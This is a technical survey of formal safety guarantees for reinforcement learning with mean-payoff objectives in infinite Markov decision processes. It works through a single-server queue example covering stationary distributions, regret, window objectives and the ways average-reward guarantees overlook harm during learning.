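# Formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning with mean-payoff objectives in infinite Markov decision processes

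## What are mean payoff, infinite Markov decision processes and formal guarantees?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most of its theory deals with tasks that end, or with rewards that count for less the later they come. But many systems, such as network routers, power plants and warehouse robots that work around the clock, have no natural end. A common score for these systems is the mean payoff, or long-run average reward, which is the average reward per step over an unending run. A formal guarantee about such a system is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, its score or some other feature of its behaviour stays within given limits.

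Two research communities produce such proofs. Researchers in probabilistic verification compute properties of an explicit model of the system, while learning theorists prove how well an agent can do in an environment it has yet to explore. Both have worked mostly with models with finitely many states, but a queue can grow to any length and a vehicle's position varies continuously. Apart from that difficulty, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on learning theory, reports significant recent progress on average reward but lists many fundamental statistical questions as open.

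### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions that the agent can take in each state and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over next states. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to every state or state-action pair. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot on a grid. The action "move east" usually takes it one cell east, but with some probability its navigation fails and it ends up one cell north.

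A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions (verification researchers say "strategy"). In its most general form, it maps the whole history to a probability distribution over actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy picks one action with certainty. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. Under a stationary policy π, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). Under a policy with memory, the chain's states are entire histories, so even a finite MDP can produce an infinite chain. Brázdil and colleagues accordingly allow countably many states in their Markov chains but only finitely many in their MDPs.

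### The queue

The running example is a server that works through a line of jobs. The state x is the number of jobs in the line, which has no upper limit. In each step, either a job arrives (with probability p = 0.2), a job leaves (with probability q, if the line is not empty), or nothing changes. The agent sets q by choosing weak service (0.1), slow service (0.3) or fast service (0.4). The reward in each step is −x.

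Queues like this are common test cases. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses a discrete-time queue in which the action is also the probability of completing a service, but the buffer is finite. In *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control* (2026), the agent picks a service rate from a list, and even the lowest rate exceeds the arrival rate, so no choice can make the line grow forever. The present example includes the weak service so that this can happen.

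Suppose that the agent always uses the same service. What does the line look like in the long run? The answer is the chain's stationary distribution, a probability distribution π over states that one further step leaves unchanged. Between any two climbs from x to x + 1 the line must come back down from x + 1 to x, so over a long time the two moves are equally frequent:

π(x) · p = π(x + 1) · q.

Hence π(x + 1) = ρπ(x) with ρ = p/q, and π(x) = π(0)ρ^x. The probabilities must sum to 1. For ρ < 1 the geometric series 1 + ρ + ρ² + … equals 1/(1 − ρ), which gives π(0) = 1 − ρ and

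π(x) = (1 − ρ)ρ^x.

The balance argument needs no further check because positive numbers that satisfy these balance equations and sum to 1 are the steady-state probabilities, a result that lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the guessing theorem. The mean length, Σ xπ(x), is ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives 2 under slow service (ρ = 2/3) and 1 under fast service (ρ = 1/2). The tails differ more than the means, since the probability that ten or more jobs are waiting is ρ¹⁰, or about 1.7% under slow service and 0.1% under fast service.

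Weak service has ρ = 2. The balance equations then make each length twice as likely as the one before it, and probabilities that keep doubling cannot sum to 1, so there is no stationary distribution. TU Berlin's *Birth-Death Processes and the M/M/1 Queue* likewise states that, for the continuous-time version of the queue, both formulas are valid only for ρ < 1. The cause is upward drift. While jobs are waiting, the line gains 0.2 jobs per step and loses 0.1, so after n steps it holds roughly n/10 jobs. Its average length up to then is roughly n/20, which grows without limit.

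The agent can also choose the service based on the length of the line. The balance equation is then π(x + 1) = π(x) · p/q(x + 1), where q(x + 1) is the service chosen at length x + 1. If the agent uses slow service for one or two jobs and fast service for three or more, the mean length is 30/23, or about 1.3. A stationary distribution still exists if the agent uses weak service at short lengths, provided that it switches to slow or fast service from some length on.

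### End components

In an MDP with several separate regions, the long-run average depends on which region the run ends up in. Such a region is called an end component. It consists of a set of states and a set of actions such that an agent using only these actions can get from any state in the set to any other but can never leave the set. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. For example, if a robot can slide from an upper floor to a lower one but cannot climb back, its MDP has two maximal end components, one per floor.

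In a finite MDP, whatever the policy, a run ends up staying forever in one maximal end component with probability 1, a fact that Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, use as a starting point. The best mean payoff from a state therefore splits into two parts. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, write it as the maximum over policies of

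Σ_M Pr(the run stays in M forever) · v_M,

where M ranges over the maximal end components and v_M is the best average within M. The best average is the same from every starting state within M.

An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy, as is the case for the queue. The agent cannot refuse arrivals, so no finite set of queue lengths is closed, and the only maximal end component is the entire queue. Under weak service, the run stays inside this component but still drifts away from every state in it, which cannot happen in a finite MDP.

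### Mean payoff

For a run with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the mean payoff is

lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n)(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

The lim inf is the lowest value that the running averages approach again and again. An ordinary limit would be simpler, but it may not exist. For example, an agent could run the queue on slow service for 1 step, fast for 2, slow for 4, fast for 8, and so on. At the end of a long slow phase, slow service has taken up about two thirds of all steps, so the average length so far is about 5/3. At the end of a long fast phase it is about 4/3. The average keeps swinging between these values, so it has no limit. With reward −x, the lim inf is −5/3, the worse of the two, which makes it the cautious choice for a guarantee. Bounded rewards keep such swings bounded, but unbounded rewards may not. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total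 Payoff Objectives*, give a chain of states with reward (−1)ⁿ2ⁿ in step n, for which the lim inf is −∞ and the lim sup (the highest such value) is +∞.

Authors differ on where they take the expectation. Křetínský and Meggendorfer define the mean payoff of a single run, as above, and then study its distribution over runs. Agarwal and colleagues take the lim inf of the expected average over n steps. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) proves that the expected value of the first quantity never exceeds the second. The proof shifts all rewards so that the smallest becomes zero, which is impossible for the queue because its reward −x has no minimum. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses the lim sup of expected averages instead.

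For finite MDPs, the choice of definition makes little difference. According to *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2017), some stationary deterministic policy attains the best value, and the expected averages under it converge. For infinite MDPs, the definitions can give different values, so the first thing to check in a theorem is which one it uses. The definitions agree for the queue under constant slow or fast service, where the mean payoff from any starting length is Σ π(x)r(x), which equals −2 or −1.

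### Discounted reward

Most work in reinforcement learning maximises something else, the expected discounted reward

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps ahead has a weight of about 0.00004.

Discounting amounts to assuming that the run will soon end. Suppose the system jumps back to its starting state with probability 1 − γ after every step. It then runs for an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps between jumps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. A proof in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the fact that the average reward of this system equals 1 − γ times the discounted reward of the original. As γ approaches 1, the jumps become rare, and the best discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ converges to the best average reward, as *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) notes.

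Short of that limit, the two criteria can disagree badly. Suppose fast service carries a fee of 2 per step, weak service is free, γ = 0.9, and the line starts empty. Under constant weak service, the expected length after t steps is at most 0.2t, so the discounted cost, again multiplied by 1 − γ, is at most 1.8. Under constant fast service it is at least 2. Weak service is therefore better by the discounted criterion, but it lets the line grow forever, so its mean-payoff cost is infinite. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, write more generally that discounted reward is very easy to optimise but essentially reflects a limited time horizon, and that average reward describes performance over a long or unknown horizon much better.

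The average criterion pays for this with harder mathematics. For a fixed policy, the discounted value V satisfies V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s)V(s′). Start from any guess for V, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the error shrinks by at least a factor γ each time. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. The corresponding equation for the average reward g is

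g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s)h(s′),

where h, the bias, measures how much total reward a start in s gains or loses relative to other starts. Adding a constant to h gives another solution. With no unique fixed point the operation cannot be a contraction in any norm, and *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies this as the technical obstacle of the average-reward setting. Nor does it help much to keep the discount and push γ towards 1: as Kazemi and colleagues observe, this weakens the contraction and slows learning down.

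For the queue with constant service, one can solve the equation by hand. In terms of costs, the solution is g = p/(q − p) and h(x) = x(x + 1)/(2(q − p)), which reproduces the averages 2 and 1. Under slow service, h(x) = 5x(x + 1), so starting with ten jobs instead of none adds 550 job-steps (one job waiting for one step) over the whole future. The mean payoff stays the same because 550 divided by the number of steps tends to zero. The bias h(x) grows without limit as x increases, whereas in a finite MDP it always has a largest value.

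### Countable, continuous and very large state spaces

The word "infinite" covers two situations, and authors sometimes use "large" for a third. In a countable state space, one can number the states. Examples include the queue and programs with unbounded counters or stacks. Others are the two queues with infinite buffers and unknown service rates in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), and the chemical models that Andriushchenko and colleagues discuss, in which a state records the number of molecules of each species. Probabilities are still sums over states, but the sums have infinitely many terms and can diverge. An algorithm also needs a finite description of the MDP, such as the few rules that define the queue. A countable MDP may not have one, and Mayr and Munday point out that a computational problem about it is then not well defined.

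Positions and speeds form a continuous state space. Sums over states become integrals, and a run typically never returns to exactly the same state. An agent therefore cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting what happened on earlier visits, and has to assume some regularity, such as nearby states behaving alike. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that proofs for continuous domains often rely on structure such as linearity for this reason.

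Every theorem about finite MDPs applies to a very large finite model, and only time and memory limit the analysis. Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limits at a few thousand states for linear programming and a few million for iterative methods that go through the whole model. The largest model in the average-reward comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues had 284,446 states, and the model checker Storm solved it in 1.3 seconds. Cutting off an infinite model to make it finite can change the answer. If the queue turns away arrivals once it holds 100 jobs, it has a stationary distribution even under weak service, with a mean length of about 99, while the true mean without the cap is infinite.

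### Kinds of guarantee

The strongest possible guarantee depends first on how much is known about the model. In the white-box setting, all transition probabilities are known. In the black-box setting of Agarwal and colleagues, an algorithm is given the available actions and a lower bound p_min > 0 on all non-zero transition probabilities, and it can sample the outcomes of actions. For the queue, p_min could be 0.1. The grey-box setting adds the number of possible successors for each state-action pair, which for the queue is three when jobs are waiting and two when the line is empty.

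It matters just as much whether the guarantee covers the final policy or the agent's behaviour while it is still learning. A proof about the final policy does not carry over to the learning period, because an agent can let the line grow to thousands of jobs before it learns to provide fast service.

| Guarantee | Example for the queue | Concerns | Usual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The mean length is 2 | Final policy | White box |
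| Certified interval | The mean length is between 1.99 and 2.01 | Final policy | White box |
| PAC interval | The same, with probability at least 1 − δ | Final policy | Grey or black box |
| Regret bound | By step T the learner has lost at most f(T) against the best policy | Learning phase | Black box, plus assumptions on the model |
| Convergence in the limit | The learner's policy eventually becomes optimal | Final policy | Black box |

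Linear programming finds the exact value of any known finite MDP in polynomial time, as noted in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017). Andriushchenko and colleagues divide exact tools into those that compute with exact fractions and those that are exact only up to floating-point rounding. They separate both from tools with a guaranteed precision ε and tools with no guarantee.

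A certified interval consists of a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to enclose the true value. The upper bound is a recent addition. Brázdil and colleagues report that, until about a decade ago, standard model checkers approximated the probability of reaching a target from below and had no sound rule for stopping, so they could return a number far from the true one. For mean payoff, having a stopping rule also depends on which estimate is computed. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) compares two estimates for a Markov chain, where vₙ is the expected total reward over n steps. Both vₙ/n and, in chains without periodic behaviour, the latest increase vₙ₊₁ − vₙ approximate the mean payoff, but only the increase comes with a stopping criterion.

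A probably approximately correct (PAC) result is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the random samples the algorithm draws. With δ = 0.05, up to one analysis in twenty may return an interval that misses the true value, possibly by a wide margin. The algorithm usually samples from simulations that it can restart, so what happens during sampling harms nobody and is not measured. Agarwal and colleagues also point to PAC results for agents that learn within a single run.

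Regret is the total reward that a learner loses, up to time T, against the best policy for the true environment:

R(T) = T · g⋆ − (r₁ + … + r_T),

with g⋆ the best mean payoff. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the loss per step tends to zero. Here the object of the proof is the learning phase itself, mistakes included, but only their sum. Suppose that a learner has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 steps of the queue. Its line was then 0.1 jobs longer on average than under constant fast service, which sounds harmless. Working off a single surge of 19 jobs with fast service would account for 950 of the 1,000. Regret is also relative to a policy that may itself perform poorly. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) avoids this by bounding the total queue length directly, with an empty queue as the baseline.

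Some proven bounds are impractical to use. Agarwal and colleagues describe a simple way to derive PAC bounds on mean payoff from earlier theorems, but reject it because it requires an astronomical number of samples even for Markov chains with a handful of states. A regret bound may also contain constants that depend on the unknown environment, so the operator knows how fast regret can grow but can't calculate a numerical limit.

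Convergence in the limit is the weakest of these guarantees. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, a learner's policy becomes optimal in an unknown, finite, communicating MDP. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, or on how far the policy is from optimal if someone stops the learner after, say, a million steps.

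## What does a guarantee on the long-run average say about safety?

Proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. A bound on the mean payoff can serve as the specification, but how well it captures safety depends on what the rewards represent and what can happen after a failure.

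### Failure as a reward

Suppose each step in a failed state has reward 1 and every other step has reward 0, so a low mean payoff is good. If a robot can fall down a stairwell and has no way back up, failure is absorbing, which means the system never leaves it. If the robot falls in step 1,000, its average reward after n steps is about (n − 1,000)/n, which tends to 1. If it never falls, the average stays at 0. The expected mean payoff is therefore the probability that the robot ever falls. For a finite MDP, the end-component formula of Agarwal and colleagues gives the same result, since the foot of the stairs is an end component of value 1 and all others have value 0. Maximising the mean payoff gives the highest probability of a fall under any policy, and minimising it gives the safest policy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that worst-case verification and best-case optimisation are mathematically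 dual, so the same algorithms solve both.

An engineer can also change the model to make failure absorbing, so that a run that fails once stays failed. The mean payoff then equals the probability that the original system fails at least once. But the changed model has no recovery, so a brief failure counts as much as a permanent one.

If the model lets the system leave the failed states, the mean payoff is the fraction of time the system spends in them. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, use 0/1 rewards of this kind to count how often a run takes a given action. In one of their examples, a vendor wants to maximise expected profit but may send out catalogues with a long-run frequency of at most f. The same constraint would be a safety requirement if the action were a risky manoeuvre.

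### More than ten jobs in the line

Suppose the queue is in failure whenever more than 10 jobs are waiting. The fraction of time in failure is π(11) + π(12) + … = ρ¹¹, which is about 0.0005 under fast service and 0.012 under slow service. Under either service, however, the queue fails at some point with probability 1. From any length up to 10, eleven arrivals in a row are enough to cause failure, and their probability is 0.2¹¹, or about 2 in 100 million. Since the probability of failure is at least this high in every block of eleven steps, the probability of never failing is zero. Adapting the service to the length of the line cannot prevent this, because the agent has no influence on arrivals.

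If the engineer makes this failure absorbing, the mean payoff is 1 under every policy, so it no longer distinguishes good service from bad. The same happens in any system whose risk of failure per step never falls below some fixed positive level. The mean payoff does not reflect the time until failure, which averages about 20,400 steps under fast service and about 2,450 under slow service when the line starts empty.

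The fraction of time has a different weakness, because it combines how often failures occur with how long they last. Under fast service, an excess begins about once in 10,240 steps and lasts 5 steps on average, which gives the fraction of about 0.0005 above. A system that failed once in ten million steps, for 5,000 steps each time, would have about the same fraction.

The choice of which quantity to average also matters. If an operator has proved only that the mean length of the line is 1, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the line holds eleven or more jobs at most 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. The true figure under fast service is 0.05%. An operator who cares about long lines should therefore ask for a bound on the average 0/1 reward.

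### What the average leaves out

Changing finitely many rewards shifts the average after n steps by a fixed amount divided by n, which tends to zero. Verification researchers call the mean payoff prefix-independent because adding or removing a finite prefix of a run doesn't change its value. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the objective of never leaving a safe set lacks this property. A run that leaves the safe set at the start violates that objective regardless of what happens later.

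Kazemi and colleagues define a safety specification as a requirement for which every violating run has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run. A mean-payoff requirement can still be satisfied after any finite prefix if the continuation is good enough. The absorbing encoding avoids this problem only because its model contains no such continuation after a failure.

The long-run average therefore does not reflect harm during learning. Suppose a learner keeps the queue on weak service for a million steps and then switches permanently to fast service. By then about 100,000 jobs are waiting, and clearing them takes roughly another 500,000 steps. The learner's mean payoff is −1, the same as if it had used fast service from the beginning. The backlog increases regret but does not affect the mean payoff of the final policy.

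Failures can even recur forever without affecting the average. If a policy causes a one-step failure in steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are 20 failures in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, and the fraction of time in failure tends to zero. In a finite MDP a stationary policy can't do this, since any state it visits infinitely often takes up a positive share of the time. Policies with memory can, and some optimal ones do something similar. When Chatterjee and colleagues construct a policy that has to divide its time between two separate loops, they let it cross between them with a frequency that tends to zero, so that the crossings don't affect the average. The policy still visits every state of the end component infinitely often, including any hazardous ones.

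Rare failures with a positive long-run frequency do affect the average, but only in proportion to their cost. A failure that costs 1,000 and happens once in a million steps adds 0.001 to the average cost. If allowing this failure reduces other costs by 0.002 per step, a policy that allows it has a lower average cost than one that avoids it.

### The case for ignoring the beginning

Defenders of average criteria regard some of this as an advantage. Kazemi and colleagues study agents that learn over a single lifetime, without resets. They consider only requirements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as returning to a charger again and again, because the agent can then keep learning whatever has happened so far. The solutions of discounted problems depend on where the run starts, which they consider undesirable in a task that goes on indefinitely. They add that discounting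 is often incompatible with function approximation, which uses neural networks or similar methods instead of a table of values.

This is a good argument against discounting, but it doesn't make early harm acceptable. The convergence proof also assumes that the MDP is communicating, or nearly so. In a communicating MDP, no failure that the model records is permanent. The robot at the foot of the stairs violates this assumption. An operator who wants the benefits of the average criterion but also cares about what happens during learning needs a second requirement.

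### Expected value and individual runs

The expected mean payoff also averages over runs. Suppose one policy yields either a reward of 1 in every step or a reward of 0 in every step, each with probability 1/2, while another policy always yields 0.5. Both have an expected mean payoff of 0.5, even though half the runs of the first policy earn nothing.

The expectation semantics compares policies by this expected value. The satisfaction semantics fixes a threshold and compares policies by the probability that a run's mean payoff is at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the steady policy succeeds with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the gamble does better because the steady policy never reaches that threshold. The expected value may be all that matters to a company with thousands of independent machines, but it is a poor guide for someone who runs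 a single power plant.

Under constant slow or fast service, the queue has the same average on every run (with probability 1), so the two semantics agree. They differ when a run can settle in end components with different values.

Chatterjee and colleagues combine the two by looking for the policy with the highest expected mean payoff among those whose mean payoff reaches a given floor with a given probability. An investor, for example, may want the highest expected return subject to a 95% probability that the long-run average is not a loss. With several rewards, the policy may have to reach all the floors in the same run with a given probability, or each floor with its own probability. In another of their examples, a download service promises its premium customers an expected 10 Mbps, with at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%.

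Their solution is a linear program whose main variables are the long-run frequencies of actions. For each set N of floors, the program has a separate copy of these variables for the runs that are to reach the floors in N. The constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities, hold the average reward in each copy at or above its floors, and make the frequencies in all copies that include floor i add up to at least the required probability. With n rewards there are 2ⁿ sets N, which is why the entry in the table below is exponential. If the floors apply jointly, two copies are enough, one for runs that reach all the floors and one for the rest.

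| Requirement besides the expected value | Time to solve | Memory states, exact policy | Memory states, within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floor, probability 1 | Polynomial | 1 (no memory) | 1 (no memory) |
| One floor, given probability | Polynomial | 2 | 2 |
| n floors, probability 1 | Polynomial | Infinitely many | 2 |
| n floors jointly, given probability | Polynomial | Infinitely many | 3 |
| n floors, each with its own probability | Polynomial in the model, exponential in n | Infinitely many | At most 2ⁿ + 1 |

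These results by Chatterjee and colleagues apply to finite MDPs, and the finite memory sizes are for policies that may update their memory at random. A problem with both joint and separate floors is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist.

Even a single floor can require memory. Suppose that the agent is in a safe end component and can leave it permanently for a higher expected reward and some risk of ruin, and that the best compromise is for a third of all runs to leave. A stationary policy can't achieve this, because it will eventually leave if its probability of leaving on each visit is positive, and will never leave if that probability is zero. The agent has to make one random choice and remember the result. The example also shows a weakness of probabilistic floors. A policy can meet a 95% floor while giving up on a randomly chosen 5% of runs, and the floor doesn't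 limit how badly those runs go.

### Windows

A satisfaction threshold also applies to the whole infinite run, so it too fails to constrain finite stretches. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) gives a sequence in which the reward is −1 once and then +1 once, then −1 twice and +1 twice, with each stretch one step longer in every round. At the end of the n-th stretch of −1s, the total is −n after n² steps, so the average is −1/n. The mean payoff is therefore 0, even though the stretches of −1s grow without limit. The paper's more practical example is a power plant that has to supply 10 MW on average. It could meet this target by supplying 240 MW for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23.

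A window objective rules out such behaviour. Its fixed form requires that, from every point of the run after a finite opening stretch, the average payoff from that point reaches a threshold λ within a set number of steps ℓ. For the power plant, ℓ could be an hour. The bounded form requires only that some ℓ works for the run. The sequence above fails both forms for every λ above −1, because it eventually has a bad stretch longer than any given ℓ. Any run that meets a window objective also has a mean payoff of at least λ.

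Because the usual window objectives exempt the opening stretch, they too are prefix-independent, and a learner can still do any amount of harm before the windows begin to count. A direct version has no such exemption and, as *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) describes it, requires every window along the run to close within the given number of steps. It is the only average-based objective discussed so far that constrains behaviour from the first step.

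According to Gaba's overview of earlier results, an algorithm can decide in time polynomial in the size of the model and in ℓ whether some policy meets the fixed-window objective with probability 1, and that policy needs at most ℓ memory states. The bounded form needs no memory, but its decision problem lies in NP ∩ coNP (both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs). *Life is Random, Time is Not* reports that in two-player games it is as hard as solving mean-payoff games, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

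### A floor under every run

Beyond-worst-case synthesis addresses the abandoned 5%. In *Expectations or Guarantees?*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) look for a policy that does well on average and also keeps every run above a floor. To guarantee the floor, they ignore the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent that can pick any possible outcome.

One example is a commuter who has to be at work within an hour. The car has the best expected time, 33 minutes, but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. The bicycle is safe and takes 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This plan never takes more than 59 minutes and has an expected time of about 37.6 minutes. It requires memory because the commuter has to count the delays.

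For mean payoff, the policy alternates between two modes. With a floor of 0, the agent follows the policy with the best expected value for K steps and adds up its rewards. If the total is positive, it repeats this. If not, it plays the best worst-case policy for L steps to make up the loss. Bruyère and colleagues show that the probability of having to make up a loss shrinks exponentially as K grows, while L only has to grow polynomially. Within an end component where the agent can guarantee the floor, the expected value can therefore get as close as desired to the best value without a floor. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is again in NP ∩ coNP, no harder than the worst-case problem alone. The memory the policy needs can grow with the numerical size of the rewards and thresholds as well as with the model. Because the floor applies to the mean payoff, it doesn't limit the loss over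 a finite stretch.

Gaba and Guha maximise the expected window mean payoff subject to a floor that must hold on every run, with probability 1, or with a given probability below 1. Adding any of these floors leaves the problem in the same complexity class. To guarantee the floor on every run, the policy needs only one switch, from maximising the expectation to securing the floor. Gaba requires one window mean-payoff floor on every run and a higher one with probability 1. If the higher floor only has to hold with a probability arbitrarily close to 1, more problems become solvable, but the policy's memory can grow like (1/p_min)ᵐ, where m is the number of states. With ten states and p_min = 0.1, it can reach about ten billion memory states.

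All these algorithms are for finite MDPs, and neither repair works for the queue. An opponent who controlled arrivals would send a job in every step, so no policy can guarantee any minimum payoff on every run. The window guarantee fails even without an opponent. With probability 1 the queue exceeds every length infinitely often, and from c + ℓ + 1 jobs it cannot shrink to c within ℓ steps, whatever the agent does. Capping the queue at 100 jobs makes the model finite, but the best length either method can then guarantee is 100, although the average under fast service is still about 1.

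## What breaks when the state space is infinite?

The methods described so far depend on properties that every finite MDP has. Some deterministic stationary policy attains the best mean payoff, a system that can get from any state to any other keeps returning to every state, and solving one equation gives both the best mean payoff and a policy that attains it. All of these properties can fail in infinite MDPs, even very simple ones.

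### No best stationary policy

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Puterman's 1994 textbook. The states are 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the agent starts in state 1. In state i it can stay, for a reward of 1 − 1/i, or move to state i + 1, for a reward of 0. A deterministic stationary policy that moves in every state earns 0. Any other deterministic stationary policy has a first state i in which it stays, so it remains there forever and has a mean payoff of 1 − 1/i. All these policies earn less than 1, but a policy that first stays at a large enough i comes arbitrarily close to 1.

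With memory, the agent can reach 1. Suppose it stays i times in state i and then moves. It spends i + 1 steps in state i and earns i(1 − 1/i) = i − 1 there. By the time it leaves state k, it has earned 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2 in 2 + 3 + … + (k + 1) = k(k + 3)/2 steps, so its average is

(k − 1)/(k + 3).

This is 0.69 after ten states and 0.96 after a hundred. The running average is lowest just after a move, so its lim inf is also 1. No policy can do better, because every reward is below 1.

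A randomised stationary policy also works here. If the agent leaves state i with probability 1/i in each step, it stays i − 1 times on average, and its mean payoff is 1 with probability 1. But Mayr and Munday cite an example by Ross in which randomised stationary policies do not come close to the optimum.

In a slightly different model, the optimal value is still 1, but no policy of any kind attains it. Suppose an agent that stays once in state i must remain there, receiving 1 − 1/i forever. Staying later always gives a higher final reward, but never staying earns nothing.

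Xia and colleagues trace the failure in the original example to a discontinuity. They treat two policies as close if they agree on the first k states for some large k. By this measure, "move up to state k, then stay" approaches "always move" as k grows. Its payoff rises towards 1, but the payoff of "always move" is 0. If staying in state i instead has cost 1/i and moving has cost 0, there is no such jump, and "always move" is optimal.

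Sometimes the best policy lets the state grow without bound. Suppose that waiting jobs cost nothing and the operator of the queue pays only for service: nothing for weak service, 1 per step for slow and 2 per step for fast. Constant weak service is then optimal, and the line grows forever. A policy under which the line has a stationary distribution must complete as many jobs as arrive, 0.2 per step, which costs at least 0.5 per step. *Exact finite approximations of average-cost countable Markov Decision Processes* (2007) calls an MDP drifting if every stationary policy within some fixed margin of the best average cost eventually leaves every finite set of states, with probability 1. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* states that if rewards rise towards a finite limit as the state grows, an optimal stationary policy is likely to be unstable. Optimising a bounded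 score can therefore produce an unstable system even when the optimisation works perfectly.

### Runs that never come back

Under weak service, the queue can still get from any length to any other, but it may not do so. Let u be the probability that a line of one job ever becomes empty. The next change in length is an arrival with probability 2/3 and a departure with probability 1/3. After an arrival, the line has to shrink by one job twice, so

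u = 1/3 + (2/3)u².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct because the line grows on average. From ten jobs, the probability of ever reaching zero is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

| Service | Probability that a line of one job ever empties | Expected time until it does | Type of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.1) | 0.5 | Infinite | Transient |
| Weak or slow, by a fair coin in each step (0.2 on average) | 1 | Infinite | Null recurrent |
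| Slow (0.3) | 1 | 10 steps | Positive recurrent |
| Fast (0.4) | 1 | 5 steps | Positive recurrent |

A finite chain in which every state can reach every other is always positive recurrent. An infinite chain of this kind has a stationary distribution only if it is positive recurrent. In the null recurrent and transient cases, the queue spends a fraction 0 of its time at each length, so we cannot compute the mean payoff from long-run frequencies.

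The null recurrent case has a counterpart in recovery from failure. An example in *On the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) can be read as a model of a machine fault. In state 0 the machine works and never fails again. In state i ≥ 1 the fault is in its i-th step, and repair succeeds with probability 1/(i + 1). Otherwise the machine enters state i + 1. A fault that starts in state 1 lasts longer than k steps with probability

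1/2 · 2/3 · … · k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

This tends to zero, so repair eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the expected duration of the fault is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

Now let the fault cost i + 1 in its i-th step. The fault is still repaired with probability 1, and every repaired run has a long-run average cost of 0, so the expected mean payoff of a run is 0. But after n steps, the fault persists with probability 1/(n + 1) and then costs n + 2 in the next step. The expected cost of that step is (n + 2)/(n + 1), which tends to 1, so the limit of the expected averages is also 1. Proving that the expected mean payoff is 0 therefore does not show that the expected averages tend to 0.

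From state k, the same calculation gives an expected average cost of k. *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) points out that the best average can therefore depend on the starting state, even though 0 is the only state the system keeps returning to.

If the probability of repair falls faster, to 2/((i + 1)(i + 2)) in state i, then a third of all faults that start in state 1 last forever, even though repair remains possible in every step. This cannot happen in a finite model because its smallest non-zero probability, p_min, is positive. If repair succeeds with probability at least p_min in every step, the expected duration of a fault is at most 1/p_min. The infinite fault model has no positive p_min. A positive p_min is not enough in general either, since the queue has p_min = 0.1 and still grows without bound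 under weak service.

### The average-cost optimality equation

Suppose the best average cost g is the same from every state. The average-cost optimality equation is then

g + h(x) = minₐ [ c(x, a) + Σ_y P(y | x, a) h(y) ].

Here c(x, a) is the cost of the current step, h is again the bias, now in terms of costs, and the sum is the expected bias after the step. Unlike the earlier equation for a fixed policy, this one has a minimum, which selects the action with the lowest total of immediate cost and expected bias. For the queue with cost x, the earlier solution for constant fast service also solves this equation, because fast service attains the minimum at every queue length.

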